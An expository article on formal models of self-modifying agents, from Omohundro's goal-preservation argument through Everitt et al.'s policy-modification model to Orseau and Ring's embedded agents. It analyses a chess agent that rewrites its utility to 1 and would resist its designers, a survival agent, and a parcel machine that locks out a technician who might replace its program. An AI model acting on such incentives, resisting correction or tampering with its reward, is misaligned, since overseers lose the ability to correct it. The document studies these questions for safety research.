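# Agents that can rewrite their own future policy: formal models, diagrams and results on goal preservation

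## Agents, policies and influence diagrams

A self-modifying agent pursues a goal and can take actions that change the rule by which it will act later. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its own code, and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. Both act differently afterwards, though only the robot changes itself on purpose. The standard theory of rational agents leaves out such cases because it assumes that an agent's actions change only its surroundings, from which it receives observations, while its way of choosing stays as its designer built it.

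That separation is hard to defend for an agent that is part of its surroundings. Without it, we have to ask whether an agent that can change the rule by which it will act tomorrow will keep pursuing today's goal. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently capable system would. Later work on formal models produced a theorem on goal preservation, but it covers only agents that evaluate their future in a particular way. Both the argument and the models use a few terms that need defining, most of them from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents learning from trial and reward.

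### Histories, policies and values

At each time step t, the agent picks an action a_t from a finite set, and the environment then returns a percept e_t, which is what the agent observes at that step. A *history* h is the sequence of actions and percepts up to a given step, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 and so on. A *policy* π is a rule that gives the agent's next action π(h) for every possible history h, including those that will never occur.

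A policy takes the whole history as its input, so ordinary learning does not change it. A machine that tries two conveyor belts and then keeps to the faster one follows the rule "try both, then use the faster" throughout, even though its behavior changes. Everitt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Q-learning and SARSA, two standard learning algorithms. As these algorithms learn, their map from situations to actions changes, but their rule from histories to actions stays the same, whereas policy self-modification replaces that rule.

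The agent's *belief* ρ gives the probability ρ(e | ha) that the next percept is e after history h and action a. The policy and belief together fix the probability the agent assigns to each possible future, since the policy determines each action and the belief gives the probability of each percept that follows.

A *utility function* u scores each step of a history between 0 and 1. In reinforcement learning the percept contains a number, the reward, and the utility is simply the last reward received. The general form also allows the score to depend on what the agent did. Finally, the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight utility loses with each step of delay. If h_t is the history through step t, the total utility of a whole future is

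u(h_1) + γ u(h_2) + γ² u(h_3) + …

Since no step scores more than 1, the total is at most 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that limit is 10, and the steps after the twentieth can change the total by at most about 1.2.

The running example is a machine that sorts parcels. At each step it either works or idles. If it works, a parcel reaches the right chute with probability 0.6, and the step has utility 1 if the parcel does and 0 if it doesn't. Idling has utility 0 whatever the sensors show. The percept is the sensor reading, and γ is 0.9. The machine's belief also assigns probability 0.6 to a successful delivery after working, regardless of what happened earlier.

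Two quantities measure how good the machine's prospects are. The value V of a history under a policy is the discounted utility that the agent expects from that point on if the policy chooses every action. The value Q of an action is what the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. In symbols, with E for the average over the next percept weighted by ρ:

Q^π(ha) = E[ u(hae) + γ V^π(hae) ]

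V^π(h) = Q^π(h π(h))

The first line splits the future into the current step and everything after it. The second line sets the value of a history equal to the value of the action the policy picks there. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher V at any history.

For the machine that always works, every step looks the same, so its value V must satisfy V = 0.6 + 0.9V, which gives V = 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Other policies do worse:

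| Policy of the parcel machine | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Work at every step | 6 |
| Idle once, then work forever | 5.4 |
| Work and idle in turn, starting with work | about 3.16 |
| Work once, then idle forever | 0.6 |
| Idle at every step | 0 |

Self-modification matters so much in this kind of model because the current step contributes only 0.6 to the total value of 6. The other 5.4 depends on the rule that the machine follows from the second step on. Even more depends on that rule if the machine is more patient. With γ = 0.99, working forever is worth 60, and the current step still contributes only 0.6.

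### Influence diagrams

The same kind of problem can be drawn as a graph called an influence diagram. Decision analysts developed these diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a system will do if its designers train it to optimise an objective.

An influence diagram is a graph whose arrows never form a loop, and it has three types of node. Chance nodes, which Everitt and colleagues call structure nodes, represent features of the world that the agent does not directly choose. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes hold the numbers that the agent tries to make large, and no arrows leave them. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what the agent can observe when it chooses. The agent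 can base its choice only on these observations. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws decisions as squares, utilities as diamonds and information links as dotted lines.

The diagram for three steps of the parcel machine has a square for each action (A_1, A_2, A_3), a chance node for each sensor reading (E_1, E_2, E_3) and a diamond for each step's utility. Within each step, solid arrows run from the action to the reading and the utility, and from the reading to the utility. Dotted arrows run from all earlier actions and readings to each later square, so the machine remembers its history. The total utility is the sum of the diamonds, so each diamond must include its own discount. A success is worth 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third.

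Solving the diagram means choosing a rule for every square so that the expected sum of the diamonds is as large as possible. The first square has no incoming links and allows two rules. The second has four possible combinations of inputs and so 16 rules, and the third has 16 combinations and 65,536 rules, which makes about two million policies altogether. Starting from the last square avoids checking them one by one. At the third square, working adds an expected 0.81 × 0.6 and idling adds nothing, whatever happened earlier. The same comparison favours working at the second square and then at the first. The solution is therefore to work at every step, with a value of 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 1.626. The remaining 4.374 of the full value of 6 comes from later steps that this diagram leaves out.

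The machine's memory is useless here because it already has the right probability of success. Everitt and colleagues made this point in 2019 about Markov decision processes, models in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. An agent with the correct model needs to observe only the current state, while one that must still learn how its environment works also needs links from its past.

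All of this depends on the usually unstated assumption that nothing inside the diagram can alter the policy that makes the choice at a decision node. In the formal definition that Everitt, Carey and colleagues use, every chance and utility node comes with a function that determines its value from its inputs. A decision node has no function until the agent selects one. Selecting a policy supplies the missing functions and turns the diagram into an ordinary causal model, in which one can compute the probability of any event. The selection happens outside the graph, and the policy has no node of its own, so no arrow can point to it.

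Suppose the parcel machine now has a third option at the first step, to overwrite its program with one that always idles. In the diagram, overwriting is another possible value of A_1. A dotted arrow from A_1 to A_2 shows that this choice is known when A_2 is chosen, but the person solving the diagram can still set A_2 to "work". A real machine with the new program would idle, so the diagram includes the act of overwriting but not its effect on what the machine does next.

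The equations for V and Q contain the same assumption, because π appears on both sides and so one rule chooses now and at every later step. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues describe a common shortcut that reduces a problem with several decisions to a problem with one by fixing the policies for the later decisions in advance. This works well as long as today's action cannot replace those policies. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues treat a system as an agent whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. They concede that it can be tricky to model a system that starts out agent-like and then becomes less goal-directed through self-modification or breakage.

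### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

Omohundro made his case informally, without equations or diagrams. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, claims that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. The steps are easiest to separate in Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008. Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

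1. A sufficiently capable system acts so as to maximise the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro appeals here to the expected utility theorem of economics, and to the cost of violating it. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and use up resources for nothing. A system that can inspect its own design has a reason to remove such faults before anyone exploits them.
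2. The system's possible actions include changes to its own software and hardware. Omohundro doubts that barriers would prevent this for long, since a capable system would treat them as problems to solve.
3. The system can predict how a change would affect its later behaviour. In a later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he derives from this need a drive towards self-modelling and towards an explicit representation of the utility function.
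4. Later behaviour follows whichever utility function is in place later. His example is an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. From then on it works against its original goal.
5. The system judges a possible change by the utility function that it has now, and counts the whole future.

It follows that replacing the utility function will nearly always look like a bad action, and the system will avoid it.

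Suppose the parcel machine can swap its utility function for one that gives idling a score of 1 at every step. If it makes the swap during the current step, it will idle forever afterwards. Under the original function, u_1, that future is worth 0.6, compared with 6 if the machine keeps the function. Because the swap would lower the value by 5.4, a machine that meets all five premises refuses it.

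The result depends heavily on the premises about prediction and judgement, which an informal statement can easily leave out. If the machine computes its future as though it would go on working after the swap, both options come out at 6 and it has no reason to avoid the change. If it scores later steps by the new function, the future from the second step on is worth 10, the highest value possible, and the swap looks attractive. Everitt and colleagues similarly concluded in 2016 that Omohundro's drive is effective only if the agent can anticipate the effects of its self-modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. A formal model therefore has to specify which policy the agent expects to be in force at each later step and which utility function it uses to score the future.

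Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to judge by its present goal in this way. On their account, instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the ends it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has that end, so it has not failed to take a required means to any end it has. Which ends to have is a separate question, and the usual arguments for goal preservation concern only means.

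The objection has less force against an agent defined as a maximiser of expected u_1-utility over the whole future. The parcel machine compares 0.6 with 6 while u_1 is still in place, so choosing the swap would be an error by the standard of u_1. Southan, Ward and Semler question the earlier step from "this system has a goal" to "this system is a maximiser of that kind". The formal models assume that step, so their theorems cannot settle the dispute.

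Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored copy, for instance by rewarding time during which the stored function equals zero. Storing the function might take so much space that the agent benefits from deleting unused parts. An agent in a conflict might add a preference for retaliation to its utility function and show this to its opponent, because a credible threat can deter attack; he credits this case to Carl Shulman. Omohundro considered the self-referring function obscure and the storage problem unlikely, and found the retaliation case more interesting.

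In all three cases, as he noted, the trouble arises because the utility function exists physically in the world, so the agent's internals affect its score, its resources or the way others respond to it. Everitt and colleagues exclude such effects from their 2016 model by assuming what they call modification-independence, which means that utilities and percepts depend on what the agent does in the world and not on how it has rewritten itself. This assumption is harmless for the parcel machine, but it is a substantial restriction for an agent whose rivals can read its source code, so the model does not cover the deterrence case.

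The premise that the system maximises expected utility needs the same care. Omohundro presents perfect rationality as the limit that self-improving systems approach, and a system that has not reached it still makes mistakes. A model has to state how far the agent may fall short of the best attainable value, and whether that margin applies only to the first choice or also to every choice made by later policies.

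## Actions that choose the agent's next policy

The 2016 model by Everitt and colleagues makes the agent's next policy part of its action. It can therefore represent what an agent does after overwriting its program. The influence diagram of the parcel machine could show the overwriting, but not what the machine did afterwards. At each step t the agent picks a pair (ă_t, p_{t+1}). The *world action* ă_t is what it does in the world at that step, and p_{t+1} is the name of the policy that will pick the next pair.

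The model has finite sets of world actions and percepts, a set of names, and a function ι that assigns a policy to each name. The most natural names are computer programs written as binary strings, with ι as the interpreter that runs them. The agent's action at step t includes a name p_{t+1}, so its policy at step t + 1 is π_{t+1} = ι(p_{t+1}). A policy is still a rule from histories to actions, but a history now includes every name the agent has chosen so far.

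Suppose the parcel machine has two names, W and I. Whatever the history, policy W works and selects W again, and policy I idles and selects I again. Everitt and colleagues call a policy that always selects itself *non-modifying*. A machine that starts with W produces the history

work W e_1 work W e_2 work W e_3

and never changes. To get a modification, let the machine start with a policy S that always works and selects I. One possible history is:

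| Step | Policy in force | World action | Policy selected | Sensor reading | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | π_1 = S | work | π_2 = I | delivery | 1 |
| 2 | π_2 = I | idle | π_3 = I | no delivery | 0 |
| 3 | π_3 = I | idle | π_4 = I | no delivery | 0 |

A policy's index is the step at which the agent uses it, one step after selecting it. The first action selects π_2, which picks the action at step 2. A history therefore begins ă_1 π_2 e_1 ă_2 π_3 e_2. π_2 comes before e_1 because the machine selects policy I before it learns whether the first parcel arrived. Policy S gives an action for every history, but the machine uses it only once.

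### Why policies need names

The action set cannot contain all the policies themselves, although that would be simpler, because there are always more policies than actions. Suppose that there are N policies and that the agent can select any of them at every step. There are then at least N different one-step histories. A policy must assign an action to each of these histories, and at least two actions are available each time, so there are at least 2^N policies, which is more than N. The same contradiction arises for infinite sets, because a set always has more subsets than elements.

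The two names W and I cannot cover even the parcel machine's possible rules for step 2. With these names the machine has four actions, and with two possible sensor readings there are eight one-step histories. A rule for step 2 assigns one of the four actions to each history, so there are 4^8 = 65,536 possible rules.

Some policies therefore have no name, and the agent can never select them. If the names are programs, this matters little in practice, since the unnamed policies are those that no program computes. An unnamed policy can still be the initial one, as S is here, but the agent cannot keep it, because keeping a policy means selecting its name.

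This would be a problem if the best policy had no name, but Everitt and colleagues prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy. A new name is also a new action, so adding it changes the problem the policy has to solve. To handle this, they start from the best rule for world actions alone and define a policy that follows this rule and always selects its own new name. This policy remains optimal in the enlarged model as long as names affect utility only through the world actions they lead to.

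### Realistic and ignorant predictions

To compare actions, the agent needs probabilities for the histories that could follow. The belief ρ still supplies the probability of each percept, but the policy may now differ from step to step, so there are two natural ways to predict the actions:

- Under the *realistic measure* ρ_re, the action at step t is the one that π_t picks.
- Under the *ignorant measure* ρ_ig, the action at step t is the one that π_1 picks.

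The realistic measure follows the chain of selected policies, while the ignorant measure uses the initial policy throughout. Under the realistic measure, the machine that starts with S works once and then idles, whereas under the ignorant measure it chooses (work, I) at every step but never acts on I. The probability of three deliveries in the first three steps is 0.6³ = 0.216 under the ignorant measure and 0 under the realistic one. Expected utility over the whole future is 6 under the ignorant measure and 0.6 under the realistic one.

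The two measures agree if the initial policy is non-modifying, since π_t then equals π_1 at every step. Testing an agent that never modifies itself would therefore not reveal which measure it uses. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions by combining the two measures with a choice of which utility function scores the future. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but only the realistic measure.

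Both measures rely on *modification-independence*. Let ȟ be the history h with the names removed. A function f is modification-independent if f(h) = f(h′) whenever ȟ = ȟ′. For example, the histories "work W delivery" and "work I delivery" both reduce to "work delivery", so a modification-independent utility function must assign them the same score. A modification-independent belief must assign the same probabilities to the next reading after either history if the machine takes the same world action next.

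For utility functions, this follows from Everitt and colleagues' model, where utility functions take only histories without names as input. For the belief, it is a separate assumption, which they call mainly technical. They consider it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity, so that a rewrite cannot affect what the sensors report.

A designer could instead drop the assumption and have the utility function penalize every rewrite. Everitt and colleagues argue against this because some rewrites are useful, such as one that computes nearly the same behaviour in less time, and it may be hard to write a penalty that exempts only those. Their model cannot represent that benefit, though. In it, two programs that compute the same rule at different speeds are two names for one policy, so they score the same.

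Under modification-independence, every self-modifying agent has a corresponding ordinary agent with one fixed policy that produces the same world actions and percepts with the same probabilities. Because the self-modifying agent's policies are deterministic, only one sequence of policy names is compatible with any history of world actions and percepts it could produce. Those names identify the policy in force after that history, and the ordinary agent takes the world action that this policy picks.

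The machine that starts with S corresponds in this way to the ordinary policy "work once, then idle forever", which also has a value of 0.6. So self-modification adds no outward behaviour that a fixed policy could not produce. The danger comes from the agent's evaluation, because an agent that uses the ignorant measure can select a later policy without considering what that policy will do.

### Changing the utility function

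In the second form of the model, the agent selects a utility function for the next step instead of a policy. Each action is a pair (ă_t, u_{t+1}), and the policy π_{t+1} picks the actions with the highest value according to u_{t+1}, so the agent changes its behaviour indirectly by changing its goal.

Suppose the parcel machine works at step 1 and selects a utility function that gives 1 for idling and 0 for working. From step 2 on it idles, just as it does after selecting policy I. A utility function can therefore serve as the name of a policy that is optimal for it. Everitt and colleagues use this correspondence to treat selecting a utility function and selecting a policy as almost the same.

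The utility form doesn't restrict which policies the agent can choose, at least in the standard model without self-modification, because every policy there is optimal for some utility function. Given a policy π, let u^π be 1 if the agent's latest action is the one that π picks and 0 otherwise. Following π then gives the maximum utility at every step, and any departure gives less. For a policy that alternates between working and idling, u^π is 1 for working at odd steps and idling at even ones. Functions like this have little to do with what people normally call a goal, since they don't depend on whether any parcel arrives.

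Going from utility functions to policies is less straightforward, because several policies can be optimal for the same function. In the extreme case, every policy is optimal for a function that always returns 1. If that function is used to name a policy, the name could refer to working, idling or anything else, so the model has to include an arbitrary choice among the optimal policies.

Whatever names are used, selecting another policy leaves the original utility function u_1 in place, whereas selecting another utility function can also change how the agent scores its later steps. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that sets its utility function to 1 in all circumstances. If the agent scores the future by whichever utility function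 it has at the time, the command guarantees the highest possible score however badly it plays. If it keeps scoring by u_1, the command matters only through its effect on the agent's later moves, so utility modification is a special case of policy modification.

### Earlier versions of the model

In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied agents that choose their own next program. The environment can read the agent's program but cannot change it. The agent may rewrite itself into a program that no longer optimises its utility function, and Orseau and Ring call agents that can do this "mortal". Their companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describes and extends this set-up.

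Letting the environment read the agent's program already goes beyond what Everitt and colleagues allow, because the environment can then return different percepts for different programs. The companion paper also lets the environment write the program. The agent sends its next program as part of its action, and the environment returns the program that will actually run, which may differ from the one the agent sent. An infinitely fast device outside the environment executes the returned program. The action also includes instructions for a "delusion box", through which the agent can alter its own observations.

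This version allows for a survival agent, which receives utility 1 if its original program is still in place and 0 otherwise. Ring and Orseau argue that an optimal reinforcement learner can end up acting exactly like it. In their special case, the only possible programs are the learner itself and a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets its observations to zero. The learner can set the delusion box to deliver the maximum reward at every step, so it loses reward only if the simpleton replaces it, and maximising reward becomes the same task as preserving its program. Ring and Orseau support most of their results with arguments rather than full proofs, and this one concerns an agent that already knows its environment. The survival agent has no counterpart in the 2016 model, because its utility depends on its program and so violates modification-independence.

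Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, came closer to the later model. He proposed utility functions that would stop an agent from deluding itself about its observations, and then asked whether the agent might rewrite such a function in order to delude itself after all. His *self-modifying policy function* π takes a history h and returns a pair ⟨a′, π′⟩, the next action and the policy function to use afterwards. With v for value, ha′ for the history h followed by action a′, and o for an observation, he defines

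v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′)

v(π, ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) v(π, hao)

The first equation evaluates the future under π′, so it accounts for the change of policy, as the realistic measure does. The second averages over the possible observations. Hibbard's agent then chooses the action and the next policy function together to maximize the value.

Hibbard's histories contain only actions and observations, not the chosen policy functions. This avoids the counting contradiction, which arises when each policy must respond to every possible earlier choice of policy. But a policy function that selects itself would still have to be one of its own outputs, and standard set theory does not allow a function to contain itself in this way. Hibbard notes that programs can represent the policy functions, which solves this problem for the same reason that names do.

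Hibbard imposes two conditions. The environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and the agent switches to another policy function only if the switch strictly increases its value. He took the second condition from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Orseau and Ring had not specified what happens when several programs tie for the highest value. Hibbard proved that under these conditions his agent never changes its policy function. The proof depends heavily on the second condition, which forbids any change that leaves the value the same. Everitt and colleagues don't impose this condition and let the agent break ties in any way.

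### What counts as a modification, and what the model idealises

In the 2016 model, an agent modifies itself at step t if it selects the name of a policy other than π_t. Reprogramming therefore counts as self-modification, as does the damage the Mars rover suffers when it hits a rock, but Q-learning does not.

An agent's actions alone cannot show whether it modified its policy, since a fixed policy could have produced the same actions. Whether a modification took place depends on which part of the machine one treats as the policy and which part as a record of its history. For example, a Q-learning program's policy changes all the time if it is defined by the current table of values rather than by the rule that updates the table. This distinction is harder to draw when the agent is fully part of its environment. Tětek and colleagues note that without a clear boundary between agent and environment,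 it may not even be possible to define self-modification. They therefore keep the two separate and represent self-modification by special actions, which captures only one aspect of being embedded in the world.

The rover also fits the model less well than it first appears to. The model lets an agent pair any world action with any name for its next policy, so the rover could choose to hit the rock and keep its policy intact. In a real collision, hitting the rock would also determine the rover's next policy.

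The model also lets the agent make any rewrite that has a name, at any time and without penalty. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this overestimates what agents can do, but argue that the assumption is cautious. If an agent refrains from harmful changes when it can make any change, a less capable agent has fewer opportunities to make them. Tětek and colleagues add that a limited ability may amount to an almost unlimited one over a long enough time. The argument that the assumption is cautious requires that the agent can always leave its policy unchanged. A machine whose memory decays whatever it does can't do this, and may end up with a bad policy even if it chooses as well as it can.

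The model also requires the agent to know what each rewrite does. The action names the next policy, and the realistic measure uses exactly that policy. A programmer who installs a patch rarely knows its effects this precisely. If a patch for the parcel machine had a one in ten chance of making it idle, the model would have no direct way to represent the risk, because each name stands for one definite policy. The ignorant measure does not help, since it is calculated as if the policy never changes. In their conclusions, Everitt and colleagues call for a model in which the agent learns the consequences of self-modification the same way it learns about everything else.

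Finally, Everitt and colleagues assume that only the agent can change its policy, so no operator, rival or power surge can alter its program between steps. The chess agent, for instance, would have a reason to stop its designers from restoring the old utility function, but the model leaves out the possibility that they try.

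## Space-time embedded intelligence: agents computed by their environment

In the 2016 model, only the agent can change its policy. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) had already dropped this restriction. In its model, the agent's program and memory are part of the environment, which runs the program and can overwrite both. Orseau and Ring wanted a definition of intelligence that applies to machines on real hardware. They ask which initial program would have the best consequences, rather than what the machine should do at each step. Their definition combines two older ones and then removes the separation between agent and environment.

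### Legg's measure and Russell's bounded optimality

Shane Legg's universal intelligence measure (2008) scores a policy by the total reward it can expect in an unknown environment. Policies may now be random, so π(a | h) is the probability that the policy takes action a after history h. The score is the value V(π, h) at the empty history, where

V(π, h) = Σ_a π(a | h) Σ_e ξ(e | ha) [ r(e) + V(π, hae) ]

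The first sum averages over the actions the policy might take, and the second over the percepts that might follow. The reward in percept e is r(e), and the last term is the reward expected from then on. There is no discount factor because Legg admits only environments whose total lifetime reward cannot exceed 1. The symbol ξ stands for a mixture of all these environments:

ξ(e_1 … e_t | a_1 … a_t) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) ν(e_1 … e_t | a_1 … a_t)

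Each ν is a possible environment that assigns a probability to the percepts for any sequence of actions. K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's therefore gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

The highest-scoring policy is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined earlier. No computer can run it. Orseau and Ring point out that a machine built to this definition would calculate forever and never act.

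Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality* (1995) avoids this problem by holding the machine fixed and comparing only the programs it can run. At each step the program gets a slice of time, say a hundredth of a second, and resumes its unfinished computation from the previous step. If the program has no action ready, the machine takes a default action. A program's value is its average utility over a set of environments, weighted by their probabilities, and the bounded-optimal program has the highest value.

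Suppose the parcel machine idles by default, and a second program always finds the right chute but needs five steps to do so. With this program, the machine idles for four steps, delivers on the fifth and starts again, which is worth about 1.6. Bounded optimality ranks the ordinary program higher because it is worth 6 despite its errors.

Orseau and Ring merge the two definitions into an agent that can rewrite itself within fixed limits. It has t̃ computation steps for each interaction and l̃ bits of memory, which must hold both its code and its working data. Policy π_t reads the latest percept e_{t−1} and outputs an action together with the next policy, or default values if it exceeds its limits. Its value is

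V(π_t, h) = Σ_{a, π_{t+1}} π_t(a, π_{t+1} | e_{t−1}) Σ_e ρ(e | ha) [ γ_t u(hae) + V(π_{t+1}, hae) ]

Here γ_t is the weight of step t, and the weights sum to 1. Setting γ_t = 0.1 × 0.9^(t−1) gives the parcel machine's usual discounting with every value divided by ten. The examples below keep the earlier scale. The last term uses π_{t+1}, so the evaluation follows the chain of selected policies, as the realistic measure does. The optimal agent is the program π_1 with the highest value at the empty history. No algorithm can find this program in general, though a computer could run it.

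A policy in this definition reads only the latest percept, so anything it needs to remember must go into the code of the next policy. For example, a machine that tries two conveyor belts and keeps to the faster one has to rewrite itself to record the result. "Policy" therefore means the whole content of the agent's memory, both program and data. This removes the distinction between learning and self-modification, on which the 2016 model depends.

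Orseau and Ring also change the meaning of ρ from the agent's belief to the environment, or to a mixture of possible environments weighted by what people know about the world. This ρ determines the agent's score whatever the agent believes, even if it has no beliefs.

### Code that the environment can overwrite

So far, nothing outside the agent can touch its code. The *space-embedded* agent loses this protection, as the agents in Ring and Orseau's earlier paper on delusion did. It proposes π′_{t+1} and the environment returns π_{t+1}, so an action is now a pair a = ⟨a′, π′_{t+1}⟩ and a percept is a pair e = ⟨e′, π_{t+1}⟩. With these pairs, the value becomes

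V(π_t, h) = Σ_a π_t(a | e′_{t−1}) Σ_e ρ(e | ha) [ γ_t u(hae) + V(π_{t+1}, hae) ]

This is Orseau and Ring's equation 2. It leaves out the limits on time and memory for now and keeps the earlier paper's infinitely fast outside device. The proposal π′_{t+1} matters only as part of the action a, to which the environment responds.

Suppose a technician has access to the parcel machine's cabinet, and at the end of each step there is a one in ten chance that he replaces the working program for good. The machine could use its first step to lock the cabinet. That step would deliver nothing, but no replacement could follow. Whether locking is worthwhile depends on what the technician installs:

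| Initial program | New program idles forever | New program delivers 90% of parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Work and leave the cabinet open | about 3.16 | about 7.42 |
| Lock the cabinet, then work | 5.4 | 5.4 |

In the left column the open machine's value satisfies V = 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9V, since the working program survives each step with probability 0.9. In the right column a replacement is worth 9, so V = 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 9). The best initial program therefore shuts the technician out in the left column and lets him in in the right. This resistance follows from ρ and the utility function, without a built-in drive to resist. Orseau and Ring also note that a space-embedded agent can in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. AIXI cannot predict such changes to itself, and a Gödel machine could at most accept outside code through a special protocol for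 checking proofs.

The next equations remove what has become redundant. If the environment can write anything into the agent's memory, it can write ordinary observations there too, so a separate percept is unnecessary. Equation 3 therefore treats the percept itself as the next policy, and equation 4 writes it as π_{t+1}. Actions go the same way, because the agent can act by leaving something in memory for the environment to read. Equation 5 writes π′_t for what the agent leaves there:

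V(π_t, h) = Σ_{π′_t} π_t(π′_t) Σ_{π_{t+1}} ρ(π_{t+1} | h π_t π′_t) [ γ_t u(h π_t π′_t π_{t+1}) + V(π_{t+1}, h π_t π′_t) ]

The history h is now a list of memory contents, π_1 π′_1 π_2 π′_2 and so on. The agent writes to the shared memory, and the environment rewrites the contents into the next policy.

### Why no learner does as well as every other

An environment that has access to an agent's code can base rewards on that code. For every reinforcement learner π, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that gives reward 0 at every step to π and reward 1 at every step to any other agent. So no reinforcement learner does at least as well as every other in all environments, even in the long run.

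Ordinary environments can contain traps as well, such as withholding all reward from any agent whose first action is to work. But they respond only to behaviour, so two agents that act alike receive the same rewards. An environment that can read code can give π a reward of 0 at every step and give 1 to a copy of π with one superfluous instruction, although both act identically. Better behaviour would not help π, and neither would rewriting itself if the environment keeps a record of π's original program.

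Agents can still be ranked by their average score, and Orseau and Ring define the best agent as the one with the highest. An environment that singles out a long and irregular program must contain a description of that program, so a mixture that favours short descriptions gives that environment little weight. The result rules out a learner that one could recommend in every environment, which is a stronger requirement than having the best average score.

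In a companion paper on agents whose memory the environment can alter, Orseau and Ring found a related weakness of predictable agents. According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), they constructed an environment in which every deterministic reinforcement learner receives 0 forever, while an agent that chooses at random among n actions receives 1/n on average. Hibbard compares this to matching pennies, a game in which a player whose choices the opponent can predict always loses. AIXI is deterministic, so its guarantee of optimality in the ordinary setting also fails when the agent is embedded in its environment.

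### The environment as the agent's computer

The space-embedded agent still relies on an outside device to run its code. A real agent has only the computing power that its environment provides, so the *space-time embedded* agent runs on the environment itself.

In equation 5 the factor π_t(π′_t) is the probability that the program, correctly executed, outputs π′_t. Equation 6 replaces it with ρ′(π′_t | h π_t), the probability that the environment produces π′_t when it processes those bits. The two can differ if a processor overheats or runs out of time. Since the environment now carries out both halves of the step, equation 7 merges them into one transition. Renaming the merged result gives equation 8:

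V(π_1 … π_{t−1}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_1 … π_{t−1}) [ γ_t u(π_1 … π_t) + V(π_1 … π_t) ]

The whole history is now a sequence of policies. Given the sequence so far, ρ is the probability that the environment produces π_t next. The utility u scores the extended sequence, γ_t weights that score, and the last V is the expected weighted utility of all later steps. Fully expanded, V(π_1) is the sum, over all sequences that could follow π_1, of each sequence's total weighted utility times its probability.

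The time limit t̃ has gone, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. The memory limit survives only for π_1. Without it, the optimal program might be infinitely long, since nothing is yet known about the environment and a longer program can prepare for more possibilities. Orseau and Ring interpret l̃ as the number of bits that programmers are ready to write. The definition of the optimal agent is then

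π* = argmax V(π_1), over all π_1 of at most l̃ bits

Later policies can be longer, if the environment makes them so. Hibbard notes that a finite environment would make even the initial limit unnecessary.

One can picture the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of them reserved for the agent. The machine reads and writes the agent's tape as it does any other working memory, with no separate processor or special interface. The agent's tape differs from the rest of the machine only in that someone chose its initial contents.

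The utility function can use only what appears in the sequence of policies. The parcel machine's deliveries happen at a chute, not in its memory. If π_t covers only the memory, including stored sensor readings, a program that writes "delivery" there at every step is worth 10, while honest work is worth 6. The designer can avoid this by letting π_t cover the chute as well. Orseau and Ring allow this. They describe the later π_t as a window onto whichever part of the environment the utility function scores, which may be the whole environment.

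### A pattern with a heart

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with a cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each live or dead, that all update together. A live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. This rule is the whole physics of the world, so the environment computes everything that happens to a pattern.

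The agent starts as a square of √l̃ by √l̃ cells. If l̃ is 100, the square is ten cells wide and can be filled in 2^100 ways. The cells outside may be in any state. The agent's utility is 1 at each step when a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", is intact, and 0 once the pattern is gone. The agent therefore resembles Ring and Orseau's survival agent, and like that agent it violates modification-independence.

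Let the heart be a block of four live cells. Each has three live neighbours, so on an empty grid the block never changes. In an empty world, the best initial program is the block alone, with the other 96 cells dead. It gets the maximum score without doing anything one would call intelligent. Gliders are small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid and can destroy a block when they hit it. If a glider destroys the unprotected heart after twenty steps, the heart scores about 18 out of a possible 100 with γ = 0.99. If half of all possible surroundings produce such a glider, the lone block scores about 59 on average, and any arrangement of the other cells that absorbs or deflects gliders scores higher.

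If gliders come from unpredictable directions, a fixed shield may fail. Orseau and Ring expect that the agent may then need to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways, provided l̃ is large enough. Intelligence matters here only because it keeps the heart intact for longer. They don't give a pattern that does this, so the example illustrates the definition without showing how to find π*.

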